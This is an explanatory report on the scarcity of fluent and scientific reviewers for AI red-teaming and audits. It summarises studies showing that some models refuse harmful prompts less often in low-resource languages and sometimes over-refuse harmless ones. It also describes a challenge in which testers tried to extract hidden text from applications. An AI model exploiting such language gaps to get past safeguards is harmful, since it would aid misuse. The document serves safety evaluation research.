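# The Shortage of Specialist Human Reviewers in AI Red-Teaming and Audits: Low-Resource Languages and Hazardous Science

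## Who are the specialist reviewers, and what do they do?

Companies, governments and independent researchers test AI language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce their own) for dangerous behaviour, such as helping a user towards a weapon or producing hate speech. In much of this testing, a person reads what a model wrote and decides whether it is harmful, which requires understanding it. Somebody who reads only English cannot judge an answer in Hausa, and somebody who has never studied biology will struggle to tell a sound laboratory procedure from one that merely looks sound. Specialist reviewers have the rare language skills or scientific knowledge needed to write a test, run it or grade the results. They are in short supply, which limits what anyone can claim to know about a model's safety.

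### Red-teaming, audits and AI judges

Red-teaming means deliberately probing an AI system for harmful behaviour before others find it. The practice came to AI from the military and computer security, and *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) traces its current framing largely to those roots. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that AI red teams often search for inputs that induce undesirable behaviour. A red-teamer sends the model a prompt, reads the reply and tries again. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts earlier exercises by the participants' role and expertise, by whether they worked alone or in teams, and by size, from fewer than 100 people to 1,000 or more.

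An audit is an assessment of an AI system or its developer, against stated criteria, by a party independent of the developer. Some definitions also include an organisation's reviews of itself. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) split the auditor's work into evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or organisation, and verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. They want auditors to have access to non-public information and deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and to use subcontractors where one firm lacks the necessary breadth. Red-teaming can supply part of an audit's evidence, and the audit is then subject to the red-teamers' limitations.

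Test programmes can produce far more answers than people can read, so testers often use a second language model, called an AI judge, to grade them. The tester gives the judge each answer with written instructions, and the judge returns a label or a score. In a harmless example, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether another model's response displayed a role named and described in the instructions. A safety judge's instructions describe a harm instead. To check a judge, a person labels some of the same answers, and the discrepancy rate is the share of those answers on which the two labels differ. In *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025), Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues expect judges to be less reliable in lower-resource languages because data and evaluations are lacking.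 Competent people are therefore still needed to check the judges, especially in these languages, where few such people are available.

### The four jobs

A reviewer can write a test, probe the model, grade its answers, or establish the correct answers. One person may do several of these tasks, but they require different knowledge.

To decide what a test should ask, its writer needs to know how a harm shows up in a particular community or field. For languages other than English, translating an English test is cheaper than writing a new one, but the translation often goes wrong. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026), a review of 37 benchmarks (standard test sets), describes how the makers of one of them, LinguaSafe, cut the error rate in their Bengali translations from 71% to 12% by combining machine translation with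 rewriting by a language model and refinement by people. Even a perfect translation covers only what somebody thought to ask in English. For BengaliMoralBench, another benchmark in the review, 30 Bengali speakers wrote 3,000 items by hand, on matters such as etiquette during power cuts and the difference between zakat, the alms that Islam requires, and voluntary charity. Scientists who write test questions have a comparable task, because they have to separate knowledge that would really help someone do harm from what any textbook contains.

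Reviewers probe a model live, reading each reply and deciding what to try next, so a slow or bookish command of the language is not enough. Mustafa and Wu cite results from the IndoSafety benchmark, in which models that looked safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers substantially more often in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese or Minangkabau. A reviewer who had learned Indonesian from a textbook might have reported that such a model was safe. In the sciences, the reviewer has to recognise when a reply is vague or wrong at the point that matters, and know what a determined person would ask next.

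Graders read finished answers and label them. A model that doesn't understand a prompt may return something irrelevant, and a grader who reads the language poorly, or works from a rough translation, may easily mistake this comprehension failure for a safe refusal. Peppin and colleagues reproduce results in which GPT-4 gave more harmful and more irrelevant answers in lower-resource languages than in higher-resource ones, so graders in those languages constantly have to tell the two apart. In hazardous science, the grader may come in at the end of a long process. For the exercise in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), participants wrote plans on a structured form, and the plans had to pass a review and a further quality check before subject-matter experts evaluated them.

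Somebody also has to decide what the correct answers are, which is arguably the most demanding job, since a grader with a reliable answer key needs less knowledge than the person who wrote it. Even competent people disagree, and the usual measure of their agreement is kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Mustafa and Wu report that in HASOC, a series of hate-speech detection exercises, annotators reached 0.366 in English and 0.633 in Bodo, a language of north-east India and the lowest-resource of the four in the exercise. A good answer key in a low-resource language is evidently possible with the right annotators. For scientific questions, testers also want an expert baseline, which is the score of human specialists on the same test. A model that gets 60% of a set of virology questions right is alarming if virologists get 40%,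 but unremarkable if they get 90%.

### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language has little digital text and few language tools, however many people speak it. The usual reference is the scale that Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) proposed in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They searched two large catalogues and counted each language's labelled datasets, in which people have marked each item with an answer or a category. They used the number of Wikipedia pages as a measure of unlabelled text, and grouped the languages into six classes. The table gives their figures, with class descriptions based partly on the plainer ones in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022).

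| Class | Name | What the languages have | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Almost no digital resources | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Some unlabelled text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | A few labelled datasets and a support community | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Irish |
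| 3 | The Rising Stars | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Bengali |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Much unlabelled text, less labelled data than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | The Winners | A dominant online presence and heavy investment | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese |

Class 0 alone holds 88% of the languages. It is less clear which classes count as "low-resource". Joshi and colleagues describe classes 0 to 2 as having limited or no data, whereas *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) says the scale places most low-resourced languages in classes 0 to 3. In *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, Nigatu and colleagues (2024) analysed 150 papers that used the term and found limited agreement on its meaning. The papers most often meant a lack of data, but some meant a lack of people, whether native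 speakers, linguists or researchers in language technology. The lack of people is the meaning closest to the reviewer problem.

The low-resource label depends little on the number of speakers. Bengali has about 230 million native speakers, yet researchers commonly class it as low-resource, as Mustafa and Wu point out. It is a borderline case. MultiJail, a multilingual safety benchmark, lists it as low-resource, but *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* puts it in the medium group because its share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, is between 0.1% and 1%. *Structural Silence* (2026) also gives it an intermediate position, with some research on tasks such as machine translation and much less in technical subjects. A test programme in Bengali has plenty of people who can read the answers, but it is difficult to find, train and pay those who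 can also do one of the four jobs.

Mustafa and Wu distinguish three forms of scarcity that the label "low-resource" combines. Data scarcity is a lack of text for training models in a language, and evaluation scarcity is a lack of tests designed for that language. Institutional scarcity is a lack of research infrastructure, capacity to annotate data, and community representation in building tests. A language can have one form without the others. Bengali has little digital text for its number of speakers, yet their review includes two safety benchmarks made for it. Central Asia, the Indigenous languages of the Americas and much of sub-Saharan Africa are largely absent from the review.

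Institutional scarcity affects reviewers most directly, and having willing speakers is not always enough to overcome it. In the Aya project, Cohere Labs and volunteers around the world built multilingual models and datasets. Peppin and colleagues report that a motivated group of 35 Burmese speakers withdrew from the project when civil war broke out in Myanmar. Other volunteers had to cut meetings short because of power outages or unstable internet connections.

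### Hazardous science

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, the usual grouping of mass-casualty weapon risks. Much of the knowledge involved is dual-use, meaning that the same research can serve medicine or energy and also a weapon. Testers mostly want to know how much uplift a model gives, meaning how much further a person gets with it than with other available resources, such as an internet search. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released models with additional safeguards after they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological weapons.

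Grading answers in these fields takes practical laboratory judgement as well as book knowledge. A bread recipe can list the right flour, temperature and times and still fail a beginner because it leaves out how the dough should feel. Laboratory procedures have the same problem, usually worse. Someone who has read the literature can check an answer's facts, but it takes laboratory experience to judge whether a missing step would delay a novice for months or whether anyone could fill it in within an hour. A grader without that experience can raise the alarm over an impressive answer that wouldn't work, or pass a dull one that supplies exactly what a beginner lacked. This argument is based on the nature of laboratory skill, not on measurements, but it fits the warning from Bengio and colleagues that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk.

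Secrecy further reduces the number of available reviewers. Developers withhold details of their CBRN threat models (their accounts of who might attempt what, and how), partly because publishing them could help someone misuse a system, as Brundage and colleagues note. Reviewers who need these details therefore go through vetting, which can include government security clearance. Vetted biologists who also read a low-resource language are even rarer.

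### Where safety training and human review both run thin

The shortage matters more because models may not behave dependably where reviewers are scarce. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes one reason, mismatched generalization, in which a model's abilities extend to domains that its safety training did not cover. For example, a model may learn a language from web text even though its developer trained it to decline harmful requests almost entirely in English.

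The models in that paper, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, are long out of date, but the problem seems to persist. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and concluded that safety training in English does not transfer reliably to other languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured the signal inside models that accompanies a refusal. For most pairings of language and model, harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili retained less than 10% of the English signal. However, a weak signal does not necessarily mean a harmful answer, and four languages are a small sample. Models are also not always less safe in languages with fewer resources. In the LinguaSafe results that Mustafa and Wu discuss, Anthropic's Claude was less prone to harmful answers in Arabic and Thai than in English,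 and more prone to treat harmless requests as dangerous.

Human review tends to be thin in the same domains. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024, excluding the 28% that did not concern safety, and found that even Chinese, the second most studied language, had only about a tenth of the research that English had. It also examined 24 leading models whose developers had published system reports. Twenty of the models offered wide multilingual support, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming, though some developers may have done such work without reporting it. Testing habits probably contribute, in the sciences as much as in languages. According to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, current red-teaming favours risks that are easy to measure,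 match regulatory requirements or have caused public controversy. Safety depends on which combinations of language, subject and type of harm a test programme has examined with competent review, and a developer's list of supported languages is poor evidence of that coverage.

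## How does a missing reviewer become a gap in testing?

A test programme that has no reviewer for a language can still publish results for it by using translation software and AI judges instead. The shortage can then distort the results in five ways: nobody writes a test, somebody translates one badly, a grader misjudges an answer, a lone reviewer makes mistakes that nobody notices, or testers mistake a model's failure to understand a prompt for safe behaviour. Most of the evidence concerns languages, though a missing scientist can cause most of the same problems.

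### No test is written

*Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska et al., 2026) reviewed 43 studies and found safety datasets covering 111 languages. Of these datasets, 89.7% included at least one language from class 5, the best-resourced class on Joshi and colleagues' scale, but only 7.7% included any from class 0, which holds most of the world's languages. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe et al., 2026) found that 18 of 207 safety studies meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages.

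A language can also have a test that omits harms its speakers would have thought of. Gaikwad (2026) points out in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that testers who work through a fixed list of harms can't find one that is missing from it. Automated testers search such a list faster and more cheaply than people, but they can't detect that it is incomplete. Gaikwad compares this to pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. The calibration was sound for those people, but a 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones.

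Gaikwad's own experiment is weaker support for the argument. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts but gave 35 to the 375 translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The prompts came from an existing English benchmark, so the experiment can't show which harms that benchmark lacks. Writing new prompts is a better way to find out. For *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) extended an English benchmark to seven African languages, and data collectors in Nigeria wrote 343 prompts on matters it didn't cover, such as local government and regional conflicts. Models refused the culturally adapted prompts least often. The selection of prompts may explain part of that result, since the team had discarded new prompts that GPT-5.2 refused easily.

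### A test is translated badly

Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaSafe*, found a high error rate in machine-translated Malay as well as Bengali. In a sample of Malay prompts, 36% had errors, and refinement cut this to 3%. Human involvement doesn't guarantee a good translation. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, asked native speakers to rate 945 prompts from the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions of MultiJail, which its makers had presented as natively translated. The raters found 40 poor or unintelligible translations and 66 more with notable problems, together 11% of the total.

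One of the bad translations turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". Explaining how to warm a car is harmless, but a grader working from the English original may mark the answer as unsafe. Bad translations can also make a model look safer than it is, if it responds to a garbled prompt with something irrelevant. *Lost in Translation?* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found that some kinds of harm survive translation almost intact while others are distorted or lost, so a translated test may be sound for one kind of harm and useless for another.

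Only someone who reads the language can catch these errors, and studies differ greatly in how much they check. Many of the studies that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed used automatic translation alone. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, had reviewers check a sample of 50 to 100 prompts per language. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) had native speakers read all 440 prompts in each language and rewrite the inaccurate ones. The researchers had used Google Translate because language models often refused to translate the harmful prompts, and Akinode and colleagues had the same problem. The best translation tools may therefore be unavailable for safety tests, which leaves people with more to correct.

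### An answer is graded wrongly

Grading errors can hide harm or make harmless text look harmful. *AfriGuard* (2026) tested guardrail models, which screen text for harmful content, on prompts in African languages. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harm, while other guardrails tended to flag harmless text. Closed commercial models made far fewer errors of both kinds. A tester using Llama Guard could easily conclude that a model was safe when a tester using a different guardrail would conclude that it was unsafe.

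A few wrong labels can also change a small study's result. In Gaikwad's experiment, the highest unsafe rate for Yoruba was 24%, or six answers out of 25. A small version of Llama Guard labelled all six as unsafe, and no Yoruba speaker checked them. If three of those labels were wrong, the rate would fall to 12%.

Testers without a fluent grader sometimes translate the answers back into English and grade the translations. The fine-tuning study did this, and reviewers checked 100 of the translations in each language. Translation software can turn a broken answer into sensible English, or soften an insult that any speaker of the original language would recognise, so even a competent grader may give the wrong label.

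### A lone reviewer's errors go unseen

Even a fluent reviewer gets tired, misreads things and has blind spots. If a test programme has only one speaker of a language, and that person's label differs from an AI judge's, nobody else can check which label is wrong. The translation ratings in Zhang and colleagues' study have a similar weakness, because only one native speaker rated the translations in each language.

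With two reviewers, testers can at least measure disagreement. The simplest measure is the percentage of answers on which the reviewers agree, but this is misleading when harm is rare, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of answers on which the reviewers agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose two reviewers read 100 answers, each marks 10 as harmful, and they agree on 90. By chance they would both say "harmful" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both say "harmless" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so Pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or only about 0.44. The reviewers agreed on 85 harmless answers and 5 harmful ones. Although they agreed on 90% of all answers, they disagreed on 10 of the 15 that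 at least one of them considered harmful.

Researchers often ask for a kappa of at least 0.6. A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are correct, because two reviewers from the same city may both miss a slur from another region.

### A comprehension failure is counted as safety

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 15% of the prompts in some language, but only 28% of its answers show any understanding of the prompt. If every harmful answer is among that 28%, then 15 out of every 28 answers that show understanding are harmful, or about 54%. The overall rate of 15% may look acceptable, and may even match the model's English result, but it is low mainly because the model usually doesn't understand the prompt. If the developer improved the model's grasp of the language and did nothing about safety, the overall rate could rise towards 54%. It might not rise that far, since a better grasp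 of the language may also help the model recognise requests it should refuse.

To separate incomprehension from refusal, Akinode and colleagues gave graders a third label, "deflected", for answers that neither refuse nor do what the prompt asks. When harmful prompts were in the African languages instead of English, refusals by GPT-3.5, now a very old model, fell from 56.3% to 17.8%, and deflections rose from 3.8% to 44.1%. The compliance rate alone would not show this change, since it was 39.9% in English and 38.1% in the African languages. For GPT-5.2, deflections rose only from 3.5% to 7.6%. The label is an imperfect measure of incomprehension, because Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the English prompts, which it presumably understood.

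The problem is smaller in stronger models. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), the larger open models and the closed models gave no usable answer in 2.5–11.7% of the non-harmful cases, depending on the language, and genuinely refused in 70.4–90.9%. *RedVox* (2026), a test of models that take speech as input, rated OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 the safest overall but found a "safe-by-accident" rate of 9.9%, which counts cases where the model misunderstood rather than refused.

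### The Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin study

In October 2026, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues published *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, a study designed to distinguish safe responses from failures to understand the prompt. They tested models in English, in Yoruba, which has about 42 million speakers, and in Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that mixes English with Nigerian languages. Their 400 English prompts included 100 each on hate and abuse, harmful instructions, political manipulation and cultural stereotypes. They adapted 172 from existing benchmarks and wrote the other 228 around Nigerian circumstances.

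Qualified Yoruba speakers were so scarce that the study itself relied on Google Translate for a first draft of the prompts, which a native linguist then corrected. A native speaker translated the Pidgin prompts without software. Six models then answered all 1,200 prompts, each in a new conversation. Two native speakers of each language independently scored the answers for harm, helpfulness and comprehension, and a third person settled their disagreements.

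The published rates come from a 30% sample, which works out to 720 answers per language, or 120 per model. The table gives the rates as percentages of all sampled answers, in the order English / Yoruba / Pidgin.

| Model | Refused | Harmful | Showed understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 5 / 0 / 4 | 60 / 25 / 48 | 68 / 28 / 52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69 / 55 / 67 | 13 / 6 / 12 | 98 / 92 / 98 |
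| GPT-4o Mini | 47 / 1 / 37 | 18 / 41 / 23 | 50 / 72 / 55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 / 0 / 36 | 16 / 31 / 31 | 74 / 31 / 68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 / 0 / 8 | 34 / 11 / 46 | 82 / 8 / 50 |
| Qwen3 32B | 34 / 1 / 27 | 13 / 1 / 28 | 99 / 8 / 87 |

Qwen3 32B had the lowest rate of harmful answers in Yoruba, at 1%, but it showed understanding in only 8% of its answers, so the low rate is almost no evidence that it is safe. Anyanwu and colleagues convincingly attribute the low Yoruba harm rates of Aya 101 and Llama 3.1 8B to the same lack of understanding. GPT-4o Mini understood most of the Yoruba prompts, refused hardly any, and gave harmful answers more than twice as often as in English, so incomprehension doesn't explain its result. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood nearly everything in all three languages and remained comparatively safe, so understanding a language doesn't necessarily make a model more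 dangerous in it.

Most models understood Pidgin better than Yoruba, probably because Pidgin shares so much vocabulary with English. Four of the six gave more harmful answers in Pidgin than in English. Models did worst in Pidgin on cultural stereotypes, refusing 9% of those prompts and giving harmful answers to 44%, compared with 26% in English.

Some of the comprehension scores are odd. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 11% of the Yoruba prompts but showed understanding of only 8%, so it gave some harmful answers without showing understanding, contrary to the assumption in the invented example. The model sometimes just repeated the prompt, which could produce harmful text without any understanding if the prompt was abusive. GPT-4o Mini scored only 50% in English, although it plainly reads the language. It refused 47% of the English prompts, and the annotators may have counted curt stock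 refusals as showing no understanding.

Kappa ranged from 0.64 to 1.00 across the models, languages and kinds of score, above the study's minimum of 0.60. The perfect scores for refusals mean little because software flagged likely refusals before the annotators confirmed them. Among the harm scores, the lowest kappa was 0.66, for Qwen3 32B in Yoruba. With one or two harmful answers in 120, a single disagreement is enough to lower kappa that far. The annotators disagreed on 341 scores across the three languages, and using only one annotator per language would have hidden all of these disagreements.

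The six models that Anyanwu and colleagues call state-of-the-art were released between early 2024 and spring 2025, so their rates shouldn't be taken as those of current models. In TukaBench, which includes Yoruba but uses different prompts, GPT-5.2 refused 90.7% of the English prompts and 83.1% of the African-language ones. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal rate fell much further, from 81.0% to 43.4%.

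### The reviewing load

Six models answering 400 prompts produce 2,400 answers per language. Assuming two minutes per answer, which is not a figure from the study, one annotator needs 80 hours to read them all, and two need 160 hours in total. The 30% sample takes each annotator 24 hours, which may be why small teams settle for samples. The same annotators could cover a seventh model in a little over 13 more hours each. Adding Igbo would require two new people for 80 hours each, because the Yoruba annotators can't help unless they also read Igbo. Ten languages would need up to 20 people and 1,600 hours.

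These numbers are small compared with those in automated testing. Zhang and colleagues collected 1.9 million answers in ten languages. Reading one language's share once, at two minutes per answer, would take about 6,300 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. GPT-5.2 graded the answers, and two of the authors checked 300 of them. Native speakers helped them with Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and they used Google Translate for the other languages.

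### Why do safeguards weaken across languages?

Zhang and colleagues used those answers to separate the possible causes of an unsafe answer. They tested 61 configurations of closed models from five families, where a configuration is a model with particular settings for how randomly it picks words. Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where it separates a pupil's ability from a question's difficulty. The probability of a safe answer is:

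P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The model's ability is its general robustness, θ, adjusted for the language by δ. The prompt's difficulty in English is β, the added difficulty of the language as a whole is γ, and any remaining effect specific to that prompt in that language is τ. The parameter α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

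Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so bad translation is not the main reason particular prompts become harder in particular languages. It did matter in some extreme cases. Six of the 50 most extreme prompts had severe translation errors, compared with about two expected by chance. Native speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to an American institution, in 12 of 30 extreme prompts with perfect translations. This is suggestive, but the sample is small. High values of τ were more common for physical harms such as theft and weapons than for abstract ones such as discrimination.

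Zhang and colleagues' most surprising result was that 22 of the 61 configurations were less safe in English than in the low-resource languages. Of those 22, 16 were versions of xAI's Grok and four were versions of DeepSeek, so the result may not apply to models in general. On a second benchmark, 22 of 53 configurations were less safe in English, including eight from the GPT family. A joint exercise by several countries' AI safety institutes also found English weaker in some cases. Incomprehension doesn't seem to explain the Grok result. Zhang and colleagues found it in only 2.2% of the answers they checked, and correcting for it changed the rate of unsafe answers by less than one percentage point.

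In another study, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) looked for the cause inside three small open models, which they tested in 23 languages. Refusals of harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones. Yet an internal signal learned from the high-resource languages still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones in the low-resource languages, even in many cases where the model didn't refuse. The signal was weaker in those languages, and artificially strengthening it often restored refusal. These models apparently detect that a request is harmful but don't reliably refuse it. That fits the weak refusal signal found earlier in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, though results from three small models may not apply to large commercial ones.

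The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. *LSR* (2026) reports that refusals fell from about 90% in English to 35–55% in four West African languages, but Anyanwu and colleagues note that it tested one model and detected refusals automatically. Some of the most alarming figures are also old. The rise in harmful answers that Lucas and colleagues cite, from 1% in English to 35% in low-resource languages, comes from a 2024 study of GPT-4.

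*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) reran MultiJail on 13 models, most of them released in 2025 or later. The unsafe rate was 24.5% in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were very slightly safer in low-resource languages, while Mistral Large 3 was 8.8 points less safe and Llama 3.1 8B was 17.4 points less safe. Differences in safety between languages also don't always follow how well-resourced the languages are. On LinguaSafe, GPT-4o did worst in Hungarian, which the benchmark counts as medium-resource, and not in Bengali or Malay, its two low-resource languages.

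The average gap on established benchmarks now seems to be small for the leading models, though it remains large for some smaller and open models. But MultiJail's low-resource languages, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, each have tens of millions of speakers, and Akinode and colleagues chose only the better-resourced African languages. The small average gap is therefore poor evidence about class 0 languages, for which testers would struggle to find even one reviewer.

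## How do multilingual red teams find native speakers?

A team that wants to test a model in Thai or Yoruba usually finds native speakers in one of four ways. It can ask institutions in each country to nominate testers for a public challenge, hire speakers itself, pay professional translators, or work with a research community that already includes speakers. Projects using these methods have varied widely in how many people they found and how carefully they vetted them. Together, they suggest that fluent speakers are easier to find than one would expect given how little safety testing is done in their languages.

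### Public challenges

In late 2024 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, ran a red-teaming challenge on cultural stereotypes with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises tests of AI systems. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), partner institutes in nine Asian countries helped choose 54 experts in subjects such as linguistics and sociology, or about six per country. They came to Singapore and tested four models in English and in a language of their own country. In December another 308 people from seven countries took part online.

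The institutes chose the experts, which presumably served as the check on fluency. IMDA didn't expect the experts to know how to evaluate a language model, so the organisers gave them training, example prompts and time to get used to the software. The experts also helped to design the test. Online workshops beforehand started from an American benchmark that has no category for caste. The Indian participants added caste to the list of biases, and the Vietnamese participants pointed out that age prejudice in Vietnam tends to be against the young.

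The experts flagged 2,209 answers as biased, and annotators accepted 1,335 of them, or 60%. The online participants flagged 3,104, and annotators accepted 1,887, or 61%. By this measure the online participants were about as accurate as the hand-picked experts, but they were much less productive, averaging about six accepted answers each over 12 days, compared with about 25 each in half a day for the experts. The comparison is rough because the two groups covered different countries, but it should encourage teams that can't afford to fly in linguists.

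Some of the accepted answers would have been hard to catch without a native speaker. The Thai testers gave a model a false and insulting explanation of an idiom about older women, and the model repeated it as fact. Thais often use the idiom for someone clever or experienced. A grader relying on translation software would have seen a coherent explanation of a foreign idiom and had no reason to doubt it.

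Grading was the hardest part of the project. Each of the nine countries had one annotator for its own language, and together they had 1,380 flagged answers to read, or about 150 each. At two minutes per answer, that is five hours of reading each, and the annotators reported struggling to finish in time. IMDA concluded that several annotators per language would have helped. It also found that people disagreed about what counted as bias even after half a day of training on a shared guide.

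The staffing also makes the main result harder to interpret. Annotators accepted 67% of the flagged answers in the regional languages but 49% of those in English, and IMDA suggests that safeguards against cultural bias may be weaker outside English. But IMDA-affiliated staff graded the English answers, while the national annotators graded the others, so part of the gap may come from the graders. IMDA acknowledges that the testers may also have been better at provoking a model in their own language. And because the percentages cover only answers that a tester had flagged, they measure how often the annotator agreed with the tester, not how often the models were biased.

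A second challenge, in January 2026, reached languages with much less digital text, including Khmer, Lao, Burmese and Filipino. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), more than 80 testers came from 14 countries, and each partner institute had to nominate five people proficient in English and the local language. The testers tried to make AI applications reveal a hidden piece of text. Software could check whether they had found it, so nobody had to judge whether an answer was harmful. This avoids the grading problem of 2024, but only for harms that can be checked against an exact answer, which excludes bigotry. The partner institutes also checked machine translations of the tasks. IMDA kept the testers out of that work so that they wouldn't see the tasks in advance, which meant each country needed other fluent people to do it.

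The drawback of nomination is that an institute nominates people it knows. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative from the United States, where Humane Intelligence and the National Institute of Standards and Technology let any adult resident enrol in an online exercise. The exercise had 457 participants, and the organisers chose testers for a later in-person event from the 30 highest scorers. A multilingual team could use a similar qualifying round to find capable speakers with no connection to a university or a technology company.

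### Hired annotators

A team that hires its own annotators has more control over what they produce. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), paid native speakers wrote about 900 harmful prompts in each of eight languages: English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Serbian and Filipino. The work was the red-teaming part of Cohere's Aya project, which relied on volunteers elsewhere. The annotators translated each prompt into English, named the type of harm, and labelled it "global" if people anywhere would recognise it or "local" if recognising it required knowledge of a particular culture or history. One local prompt in Filipino asked why the Badjao, an Indigenous people of the Philippines, shouldn't be educated.

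Native speakers were free to choose what they wrote, and annotators labelled 34% of the 7,419 prompts as local, meaning that understanding them required cultural knowledge. The share ranged from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino, though some of that range may come from annotators applying the label differently. Translating an English test would probably have missed many of the local prompts.

These prompts were also useful outside the cultures they came from. Aakanksha and colleagues took 100 of them per language, had a language model write variations, and used the results to train a small model. Training on local harms alone reduced harmful answers to global prompts by 77.8%, more than training on global harms did. The evidence is limited, because the result comes from one small model and GPT-4 did most of the grading. If the result holds up, a developer has a reason to pay for local knowledge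 even if it cares mainly about harms that everyone recognises.

The most thorough hiring process among these projects comes from a study that had nothing to do with safety. Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025), in *MENLO*, a project at Meta, wanted to know whether models' answers read as though a native speaker had written them. They covered 47 language varieties, treating South American and European Spanish, for example, as separate. The steps were roughly these:

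1. Native speakers from the specific region translated the prompts and filled in local details such as holidays.
2. Candidates for the rating work took screening tests, which removed unreliable annotators.
3. One or two annotators per language received extra training as experts. They gave the others feedback and set reference ratings for some of the answers.
4. At least three annotators rated each pair of answers, using written criteria with examples.

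Between 429 and 530 people rated each of the four qualities the study measured, or about ten per variety. Their agreement was 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works with several raters and a five-point scale. Agreement was 0.54 in Pariksha, an earlier dataset in ten languages. Raters in the two projects answered different questions, so the higher score can't be credited to the hiring process alone.

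Whitehouse and colleagues chose widely used languages, and their subject matter was pleasant. One prompt was about how to politely request a second helping at a friend's family dinner. Reading hate speech for days is a worse job, and people are likely to disagree more about what is harmful than about what is fluent. Still, the work shows that a large company can assign at least three screened native speakers to every item in dozens of languages.

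### Translators and research communities

Professional translators already have tested language skills and established rates. RTP-LX, a benchmark of toxic language in 28 languages, used transcreators, who rewrite a text so that it works in another culture. Mustafa and Wu report that the transcreators earned between 19 and 54 US dollars an hour. AI judges later performed very differently on the benchmark. One small model wrongly labelled up to 40% of harmless text as toxic in some tests, while another made almost no such errors.

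Research communities can find native speakers of languages that have few professional translators. Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, has led benchmarks such as IrokoBench and AfroBench, which covers 64 languages. Native speakers labelled about 75,000 items in 15 African languages for AfriHate, a hate-speech dataset with ties to the same community. Building it took more than 20 institutions and a grant from the Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets in neglected languages and regions.

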